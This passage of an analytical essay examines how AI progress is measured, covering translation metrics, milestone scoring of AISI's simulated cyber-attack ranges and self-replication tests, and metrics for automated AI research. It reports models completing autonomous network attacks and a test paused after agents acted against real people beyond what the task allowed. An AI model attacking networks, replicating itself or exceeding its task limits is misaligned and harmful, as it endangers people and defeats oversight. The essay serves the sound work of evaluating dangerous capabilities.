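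Bar-Hillel had foreseen part of this in 1960, when he warned that smooth text would make wrong translations harder to notice. By 2018 machine-translated sentences were so smooth that scores on the standard human evaluation had nearly reached their ceiling.

### Language models, new metrics and human raters

Language models have since moved that ceiling again. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024), Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues declared that the era of language models had arrived but translation was still unsolved. Google's *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) states that language models now match or even exceed human translators for certain languages and subjects. It describes human evaluation as the most reliable method, but too slow and expensive to repeat regularly when developers release new models every month. BLEU was introduced in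 2002 for the same reason. The metrics that have replaced it are neural networks that predict a quality score or mark the errors in a translation.

The new metrics can overrate translation systems that produce many versions of a sentence and use an automatic measure of quality to choose one. If that measure resembles the metric that scores the output, a system can gain points for translations with errors that neither detects. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their ranking by automatic metrics might favour such systems, and said that the official ranking by human raters would replace it.

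For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obvious outliers by comparing translations with one another, instead of first eliminating weaker systems with automatic scores. In a separate task, WMT ranked metrics by how well their scores correlated with these human judgements. Its report on that task is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", so a good automatic metric no longer needs one of the largest models. Where the 2026 evaluation supplied references, they were machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. A system could get a high BLEU score against such a reference simply because its output resembles that of the system that produced the reference.

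A metric that agreed with human raters in one year therefore shouldn't be trusted indefinitely. Systems improve, and developers start using the metric to build them, so researchers have to compare it with human judgement again on the systems that people now want to rank. For a language in which machines still produce broken sentences, a large rise in BLEU is probably real progress. Between two systems that both translate nearly as well as a professional, a one-point difference is almost no evidence of which is better. Methods of human rating also need to be rechecked as systems improve. Crowd workers scoring isolated sentences were adequate for the systems of 2010, but in 2018 they missed what professional translators saw in whole articles.

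## Splitting replication and hacking tasks into milestones

A bad translation contains some of the right words, so even a crude count of them could track improvement in translation programs. Many dangerous tasks give no such early signs, because an attempt either succeeds or fails. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause severe harm or help somebody do so. In one such task, a model must copy itself to new servers and keep running there, which takes computing power and the money to pay for it. In another, it must cross a simulated company network and gain control of a protected part. Full success on either task means completing all of it without human help.

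A test scored only on full success can hide a model's progress, which is the worse error when the ability is dangerous. Evaluators therefore split replication and hacking tasks into milestones and count how many a model passes.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack. If a model completes each step independently with probability p, it completes the whole attack with probability p³². If the first failure ends the attempt, the model completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average, because the kth term is the probability that it completes at least k steps.

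| Success rate on each step | Success on all 32 steps | Average steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

The 0.80 and 0.90 models would probably both fail to complete an attack in ten attempts each, but the step count shows that the 0.90 model gets more than twice as far.

The Institute's results followed this pattern. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Each could use up to 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. No model finished the attack, so a test of the whole task would have scored all seven at zero and missed this improvement.

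Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the resulting errors run in opposite directions.

Attempts by the same model can differ from the start. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at software repair tasks. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different strategies. Suppose half of a model's attempts start well and succeed at 99% of steps, while the other half succeed at 81%. The average is still 90%, but the model completes all 32 steps in 36% of attempts, compared with 3% if every attempt had a 90% chance of success at each step.

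Unequal steps have the opposite effect. If a model's probability of passing is 0.99 on 31 steps and 0.05 on one, its average is 0.96. If every step had a probability of 0.96, the model would complete the whole task 27% of the time, but with these unequal steps it does so less than 4% of the time. In The Last Ones, later steps seem to be bigger. The best single attempt in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task (43%). That averages about 16 minutes for each of those 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the other ten.

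### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers have argued about similar jumps in ordinary tests of language models. In 2022, some began to call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and the trend among the smaller models did not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps usually come from how the tests are scored.

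Schaeffer and colleagues start from the observation that a model's prediction error falls steadily as the model grows, so the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, the score is about pᴸ. If the researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the result is about L(1 − p). For a sum with a five-digit answer, where each digit is a token, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the all-or-nothing score from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The paper admits in a footnote that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

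Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication and addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to give four- and five-digit answers appeared suddenly in the larger models. When they rescored the same outputs by counting errors, the improvement was gradual. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks also used those two rules.

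Several replies hold that some jumps survive a change of score:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) follows models during training on two multiple-choice tests. Performance began to improve only after the prediction error had fallen below a certain level, and this was also true of two continuous scores.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the results formed separate clusters even under a continuous score.
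- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cut-off, although the last step is plainly a jump.

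The two sides are largely compatible. Everyone in the dispute accepts that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but this doesn't prove that all progress is smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests placing more confidence in a jump that persists under other scores, prompts and subsets of the test.

The word "mirage" doesn't fit a dangerous task well, though. An intruder who fails at step 31 never reaches the target, so the all-or-nothing score describes what the victim would experience. Schaeffer and colleagues give evaluators hope that they can anticipate a jump in that score by tracking a smoother underlying quantity. The replies are a reason not to count on this, since the success rate on a single step may itself jump.

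The other remedy, more test data, takes much longer to produce for network attacks than for addition. A computer can generate thousands of additions in a second, but a single attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range can take a model more than a day.

### Two ways to estimate a rare success

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an evaluator who runs 100 attempts has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating such small probabilities. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines the bias of both methods (how far off their estimates are on average) and their variance (how much their estimates differ between repeated runs).

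The first method divides the task into sections that each end at a milestone. The evaluator starts the model at the beginning of each section, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it reaches the next milestone. Multiplying these rates gives the estimated success rate for the whole task. Phuong's team had the model continue from a person's solution to the earlier sections, while Højmark and colleagues had it continue from its own successful attempts.

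This greatly reduces the variance. If p is the true success rate and N the number of attempts, the variance of the simple method is p(1 − p)/N. With N attempts at each milestone, the variance of the product is about (p²/N) × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1), where pᵢ is the success rate on milestone i. Højmark and colleagues prove that this is never larger than the variance of the simple method. For a task with a true success rate of 1% and four equally hard milestones, the success rate on each milestone is about 32%. A hundred attempts at the whole task give an estimate with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, as large as the true rate itself. A hundred attempts at each milestone reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 points.

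The bias comes from assuming that everyone who solves the task passes the same milestones in the same order. Højmark and colleagues chose ten harmless tasks that were highly sequential, which should have favoured the method. When they counted as successes only attempts that passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good. When they counted every attempt that ended with the right answer, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and the true rate lay outside its margin of error for seven.

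Phuong's second method, "expert best-of-N", is for tasks that a model can't finish even in sections. At each step the model writes N possible continuations, and the evaluator lists them from most to least probable. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would help. Choosing the i-th item multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first item and 1/6 for the second, so the estimate falls as the expert has to intervene more.

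The trouble is that even a step that needs no help halves the estimate. The correct factor is the probability of a continuation under the model alone, divided by its probability under the expert's selection, and this is close to 1 when nearly any continuation would do. One of the test tasks was to double a number repeatedly, with eight milestones. The model succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave 0.4%, which is what eight halvings produce. A selection of the results follows:

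| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The expert estimates hardly correlate with the measured rates, so they can't rank tasks by difficulty. A correction formula can't fix them either. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding enough trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task could make its estimate match that of a hard one. The method may be most useful for showing how a model behaves in parts of a task it would rarely reach by itself.

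Milestone estimates are much better, but they underestimate the model's ability, which is the wrong direction to err for a dangerous task. The underestimate may also grow as models improve, because a weak model that succeeds will often take the obvious route, while a more inventive one finds routes that nobody wrote into the milestones. A chart of milestone estimates would then understate progress.

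### From partial attacks to complete ones

The first complete attack on The Last Ones came in April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 9.8 steps. The average had risen by about eight steps in eighteen months, so anyone who used it to measure how close models were to a complete attack would have expected the remaining 22 steps to take another four years.

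The equal-step model would have given a better warning. Under this model, an average of 1.7 completed steps implies a success rate of about 63% on each step, and an average of 9.8 implies 91%. At 91%, roughly one attempt in twenty should complete every step. The model is too crude for a forecast because later steps are harder, but it shows that an AI that completes only a third of the steps on average can be close to occasional full success.

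Part of the jump came from a larger token budget. The February average was for 10 million tokens, whereas AISI allows up to 100 million in its range tests. But the same tenfold increase had raised earlier models' scores by at most 59%, and a gain of that size would have taken Opus 4.6 to fewer than 16 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping, and buying more takes no technical skill, so a step count is hard to interpret without the token budget.

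In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The most recent models in the earlier study had averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on Cooling Tower, and none had got past the third step, so milestone scores on this shorter range had given very little indication that a model would soon complete it.

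AISI also uses a separate set of shorter tasks to track time horizons, the length of task that models complete reliably. For the ranges, it responded by building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its designers followed standard defensive practice and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the first results on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range had taken five months to build, and AISI had meant it to stay difficult for some time.

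Here the score went from the bottom of the scale to the top between one model and the next. Removing the planted route made the test more realistic, but it also removed the obvious milestones, which were the steps of that route. Success rates also don't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost per success is a useful scale once models succeed regularly, but it is undefined for a model that never succeeds.

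A collection of whole tasks of varying difficulty can capture some of the progress that models make before they can complete the hardest tasks. In the security company Irregular's collection, FrontierCyber, models attack real, current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. So GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no success on Zero Energy, could already complete some smaller tasks of the same kind. Irregular also tests single skills and complete attack scenarios separately, which makes it easier to see whether a model lacks a skill or fails to combine the skills it has.

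Changes in test conditions can also distort comparisons over time. In August 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, beyond what the task allowed. AISI had tightened the limits on internet access by the time it resumed most testing around the start of October, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The change was necessary, but a model that can't look things up online may score lower than it would have in July.

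### Detours and blocked steps

A milestone shows progress toward completing a task only if successful attempts have to reach it and reaching it leaves the rest of the task possible, but either condition can fail.

Zero Energy is an accidental example of the first failure. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines, which the designers had intended as an early stage. If AISI had given marks for that stage, the models could have missed them and still reached the goal. The mistake also means that the full pass shows only what the Astra models can do from a position partly inside the network, not whether they could have got there from outside. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

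The second condition fails when a model earns a mark in a way that would ruin its later chances. In the ranges AISI used up to July 2026, nobody was watching the network and models lost nothing by setting off alarms, so a conspicuous intruder got the same marks as a stealthy one for the same steps. On a network with a security team, the conspicuous one might be shut out after its first success, and improving at that method would never get it to the end. Its early marks would be like the height that Shieber's imaginary contestants gained from springs. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human defenders, so even complete success there doesn't show that a model can stay unnoticed.

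A model can also pass a series of sound milestones and then stop at one it can't pass. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI acknowledged that the record of steps doesn't show whether such a model lacks the skill for one particular step or loses its way in long tasks.

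The two explanations differ in what a model must improve to complete the attack. Imagine one model that passes every step with a probability of 0.92, and another that passes the twelfth step with a probability of only 0.05 but each of the other 31 with 0.99. Both complete about 11 steps on average. The first needs to improve at every step, while the second would complete the attack 72% of the time if it became as reliable at the twelfth step as at the others. An evaluator could distinguish them by starting each model just after step 12, as in the milestone method. The first would usually still fail within about a dozen steps, but the second would usually reach the end.

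For the second model, a person could also supply the missing step. A criterion that forbids human help is right for testing whether a model could act alone, but it can lead people to underestimate the risk of misuse by someone with some skill. Zorz notes that the Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### RepliBench and what the parts leave unproved

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the abilities a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power on its own, because releasing a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads would be irresponsible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that success on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

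This is large progress on the parts, but it tells us little about how often a model would complete the whole task. If every part is necessary, a model can't complete the whole task more often than it passes its weakest part, and its pass rate on that part can't be above its average. A 60% average therefore allows any success rate from 0% to 60% on the whole task. A model that always passes six of ten parts and never passes the other four would average 60% but never complete the replication. If it passed each of the ten parts 60% of the time, independently, it would complete the replication in 0.6% of attempts.

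AISI found the improvements only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources. AISI made that assessment in 2025, and the 2026 range results show how quickly such judgements can go out of date.

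A perfect score on every part would not prove that a model could put the parts together. AISI saw this in a biology test where models had to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the pieces in online databases but still struggled with the complete design, for example because they joined pieces in the wrong order. A replicated model also has to keep running, and one that runs for an hour in a test might not be able to pay its bills for a month or recover when a hosting company closes its account.

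RepliBench tests whether models can do these things when asked, not whether they would try to unprompted. In 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Failing one part of the task can be more informative than passing it. A model that cannot obtain computing power, for example, cannot spread by itself, however well it does everything else. This conclusion holds only if the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the ability and nobody gives the model computing power.

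## AI-written papers and code as signs of automated research

An evaluator can split a network attack into milestones because the network's builder knows a route through it. In fully automated AI research, AI systems would choose the questions, run the experiments and draw the conclusions without people. Nobody knows what steps lead to that, so companies and researchers often count research output, mainly papers that pass peer review and lines of code.

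### One accepted paper out of three

In 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, put its system, the AI Scientist, through what it called the "Turing Test" of science. It submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", wanted negative and unexpected results. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe how the papers came about:

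1. The system read the workshop's theme and proposed about twenty ideas. The researchers then asked for more practical subjects, such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more.
2. The researchers picked three of the roughly forty ideas.
3. The system worked through each idea several times from different random starting points. Each time it wrote and ran the code, drew the figures and wrote a complete paper.
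4. The researchers read the results and chose the best paper for each idea, without editing any of them.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which. They gave one of the three AI-generated papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45%, and scored the other two too low for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers in advance. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference 32%. The team's own reviewers thought that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

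The successful paper tested a way of training a neural network to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another graph contradicted the text. The paper also didn't cite the 1997 article that introduced the type of network it used.

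The reviewers missed some of this. The team worried that readers would misunderstand which part of the network the method changed, and one reviewer made that mistake in their summary. Another reviewer chose a confidence rating that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The team published both reviews, and neither mentions the overlapping data.

### Acceptance depends on the number of attempts

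One acceptance in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%, and even that range applies only to papers that people had selected twice. Yamada and colleagues wrote that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and had not measured how often it does. Lu and colleagues add that the selection only saved money, since the system would have produced the same papers without it, along with many others.

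An accepted paper is good evidence that an AI system can write a paper that passes review at a workshop, but it doesn't help compare this year's system with next year's. Suppose 1% of one system's papers are acceptable and 10% of a better system's are. If the worse system writes 300 papers, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 95%, compared with 65% if the better system writes ten. Somebody who can recognise a good paper will probably get an acceptance sooner from the worse system by paying for more attempts.

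Yamada and colleagues compare their selection of papers to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. But that judgement is also part of research, and an automated laboratory would have to make it without human help.

Submitting many papers raises the chance that at least one is accepted, even without a skilled selector, because peer review is inconsistent. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 in which human reviewers accepted about 17% of the papers that others had rejected. If ten such papers each have an independent 17% chance, at least one will get in about 84% of the time.

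A fairer test would submit a random sample of everything a system writes, and report the acceptance rate with the cost per paper. It would also use up a great deal of reviewers' time, so researchers have turned to automated reviewers. The one that Lu and colleagues built matches people in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones. Both score 66%, but they make opposite mistakes:

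| Reviewer | Accepts papers that were rejected | Rejects papers that were accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |

A system that can produce hundreds of weak papers benefits most from a reviewer that accepts weak papers. Lu and colleagues used their automated reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve when it runs on newer models. The trend is clear, but the scores alone can't distinguish better research from more convincing writing. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports this weakness in AI vetting tools more generally.

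The systems have improved since then. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that works on a given research problem without further help. It beat the best published result on 86 of 107 problems from recent publications. Its papers averaged 7.5 out of 10 from one automated reviewer and 5.7 from another, and both reviewers rated them above the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. However, the system revises its papers in response to simulated peer review, so they are partly shaped to satisfy an automated critic. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* had already warned in May 2026 that one of these two reviewers "cannot be trusted in isolation".

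The 86 improved results are much better evidence than the ratings. Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared the code with the written method, and found no invented references among 1,814. These checks address several of the AI Scientist's faults. The results still don't show whether AI can choose good problems, because people had already decided that these 107 were worth solving and how to score a solution.

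### Eight times as much code

Code is even easier to count than papers. One common measure is the share of new code that AI writes, which had reached 50% at Google according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). But once AI writes 95% of a company's code, that share can rise by only five more points, however much the models improve. The share can also rise without anyone getting more done.

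Anthropic published a figure without that ceiling, the amount of code its contributors merge (add to the shared version of a program) per day. On average, they merged 2.5 times as much per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster this had made the company's researchers.

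Kwa's calculation starts from the fact that research involves more than coding. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. If AI makes coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 40 hours takes 22, so the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many. Even if coding takes no time at all, a project still takes 20 hours, so faster coding can at most double the researcher's output.

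Under the same assumption, the amount of code can't more than double either, because each project needs as much code as before. Anthropic's eightfold rise would then be impossible, unless many of the new lines did less than the old ones. Kwa concluded that the assumption of fixed amounts must be wrong, and that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running an extra experiment instead of thinking for longer.

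The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. It is zero if a project needs fixed amounts of each, and grows as they become interchangeable. Let σ be the elasticity, u the speed-up in coding and R the speed-up of the whole researcher. If coding used to take half the time, Kwa's model gives R = [(u^(σ−1) + 1)/2]^(1/(σ−1)), and the amount of code rises by a factor of u^σ × R^(1−σ). When σ is 1, these reduce to R = √u and a rise in code equal to u. For the amount of code to rise eightfold, the model requires:

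| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time still spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 270× | 1.5% | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The method is attractive because the last column hardly changes. Kwa thought it reasonable that coding had become less than 23 times faster and still took more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity above 0.5. The model also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most progress. Kwa allowed for some of the ways these assumptions could fail and reached a central estimate of a speed-up of about 2.5.

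Others at METR disagreed, mostly about how much value a line of code has. Nate Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose, and that perhaps half of the code had very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. With an elasticity of 1, the speed-up is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a large conclusion from a single metric.

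Kwa had considered wordiness. In a 2025 METR experiment, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which implies a speed-up of 2.1. Kwa added that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the figure was 2.5, so longer code could explain little of the later rise to 8. This is a fair reply about wordiness, but it doesn't address Rush's point about value. As code takes less effort to write, people produce more that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and that share could keep growing even after AI writes all the code.

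AI progress also speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested estimating the speed-up in progress by raising the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55, raising the increase in computing power to the power 0.45, and multiplying the two. By this formula, if computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

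### From lines to finished software

Few AI companies publish enough to show how much the extra lines are worth, but ordinary software offers a comparison. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With the newest tools, agents that work largely on their own, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not.

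Quartz (2026) reports a steeper fall for the previous generation of tools, the interactive assistants. Lines of code rose by 741%, code submitted for review by 65% and releases by 20%. The number of lines was therefore 8.4 times as high, almost the same as Anthropic's figure, so an eightfold rise in lines is compatible with very little extra finished work. Anthropic's research may still have sped up by more than 20%, because Anthropic counted only merged code and its researchers can run an experiment without releasing anything.

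Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks later in the process, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. Kwa's elasticity is between coding and other research work, so the two estimates don't directly conflict. If Kwa's were as low as 0.25, however, Anthropic's coding would have had to become about 270 times faster, and it would be much easier to believe that the average new line of code was worth less.

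Counting pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review, avoids rewarding long-winded code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their merged pull requests within a year, and they reached the target in the tenth month. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%, close to its maximum, while output only doubled.

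Goodhart's law predicts that people will game a public target, and the obvious way to game this one is to split one change into several pull requests. The researchers found no sign that this explained the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it, but the rise in output looks real.

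The problem appeared in code review, where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is encouraging, but developers only undo a change when somebody has noticed a fault, and people were looking less closely. The 2026 paper *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds a related pattern in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. A count of merged code doesn't measure how closely people reviewed it, although a laboratory that understands less of its own code may have problems later.

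### Testing the choice of experiments

If coding is no longer the bottleneck in research, a progress metric should measure whatever is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. To separate this skill from programming, it divides the work between two AI agents. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the program, runs it and reports the results.

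The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that nobody can train on them. In an example problem they published, the task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score is how well a small language model trained on that text predicts other text. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

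The main score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favors the experts, because the model's figure averages six attempts per problem, while the human figure comes from the best of at least two.

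Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at the quality of the final result, the multiplier doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration. When they put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, although they call this a naive extrapolation.

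The way the multiplier is calculated may explain part of the gap. TasteVal compares how long two attempts took to reach the weaker one's final score, and progress on a hard problem usually slows down near the end. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 98 after 10 hours and 100 after 40. A model that takes 40 hours to reach its final score of 98 has a multiplier of 0.25, because the expert got there in 10. A slightly better model that passes 100 after 10 hours and finishes at 102 has a multiplier of 4. The final scores differ by 4% and the multipliers by a factor of 16. Both scales are valid, since reaching the same result in a quarter of the time is valuable, but a rapid rise in the multiplier need not mean a rapid rise in what models can discover.

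TasteVal also gives models a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few problems, either drop could be due to chance. Human experts' performance might also have fallen as much, but none tried this version.

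TasteVal used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the result may reflect the short, well-defined problems more than a weakness of the models. More importantly, TasteVal doesn't test how well a researcher chooses problems, because it always supplies them. If models become good at everything else, choosing problems could become the new bottleneck, and the multiplier could keep rising without research speeding up.

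### Researchers' time and companies' spending

Another approach is to measure what happens inside the companies. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, including how researchers spend their working time. Software would record how long they spend writing code, designing experiments, reading papers, directing AI systems and checking the systems' output. A large shift from doing the work themselves to directing and checking AI systems would be strong evidence of automation, and a fall in the hours spent checking would reveal the problem with review that code counts don't show. But the software can't record a researcher thinking on a walk. Time use also changes when a company changes its priorities, and hours don't measure the quality of the work.

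Capital share, another of the metrics, is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. It should rise as machines replace paid staff. A company that spends $8 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it adds a $10 billion training run, the share rises to 90%, even though AI does no more of the research. Chip prices and waste can also change the share. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power, which would separate what goes to training runs from what goes to AI agents doing research.

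Both metrics can also fail to show the change that matters most. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as setting its direction, still limits the overall pace. If people still do 5% of the original work at their old speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before. If they still do 1%, the limit is 100 times. Automating that last 1% removes the limit, leaving computing power as the main constraint, but on a chart of researchers' time or company spending it could look like a tiny change at the end of a long trend.

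One of the fourteen metrics looks for the effect of faster research by tracking how much less computing power companies need each year to reach the same test score. A sudden improvement would be a sign that research had sped up, although better data or larger training runs could also cause it. This sign would also come late, because somebody has to build and test the improved models first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics have this delay. Tests such as TasteVal can provide earlier evidence, but with less certainty about what will happen in a real laboratory.

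## Company thresholds for automating AI research

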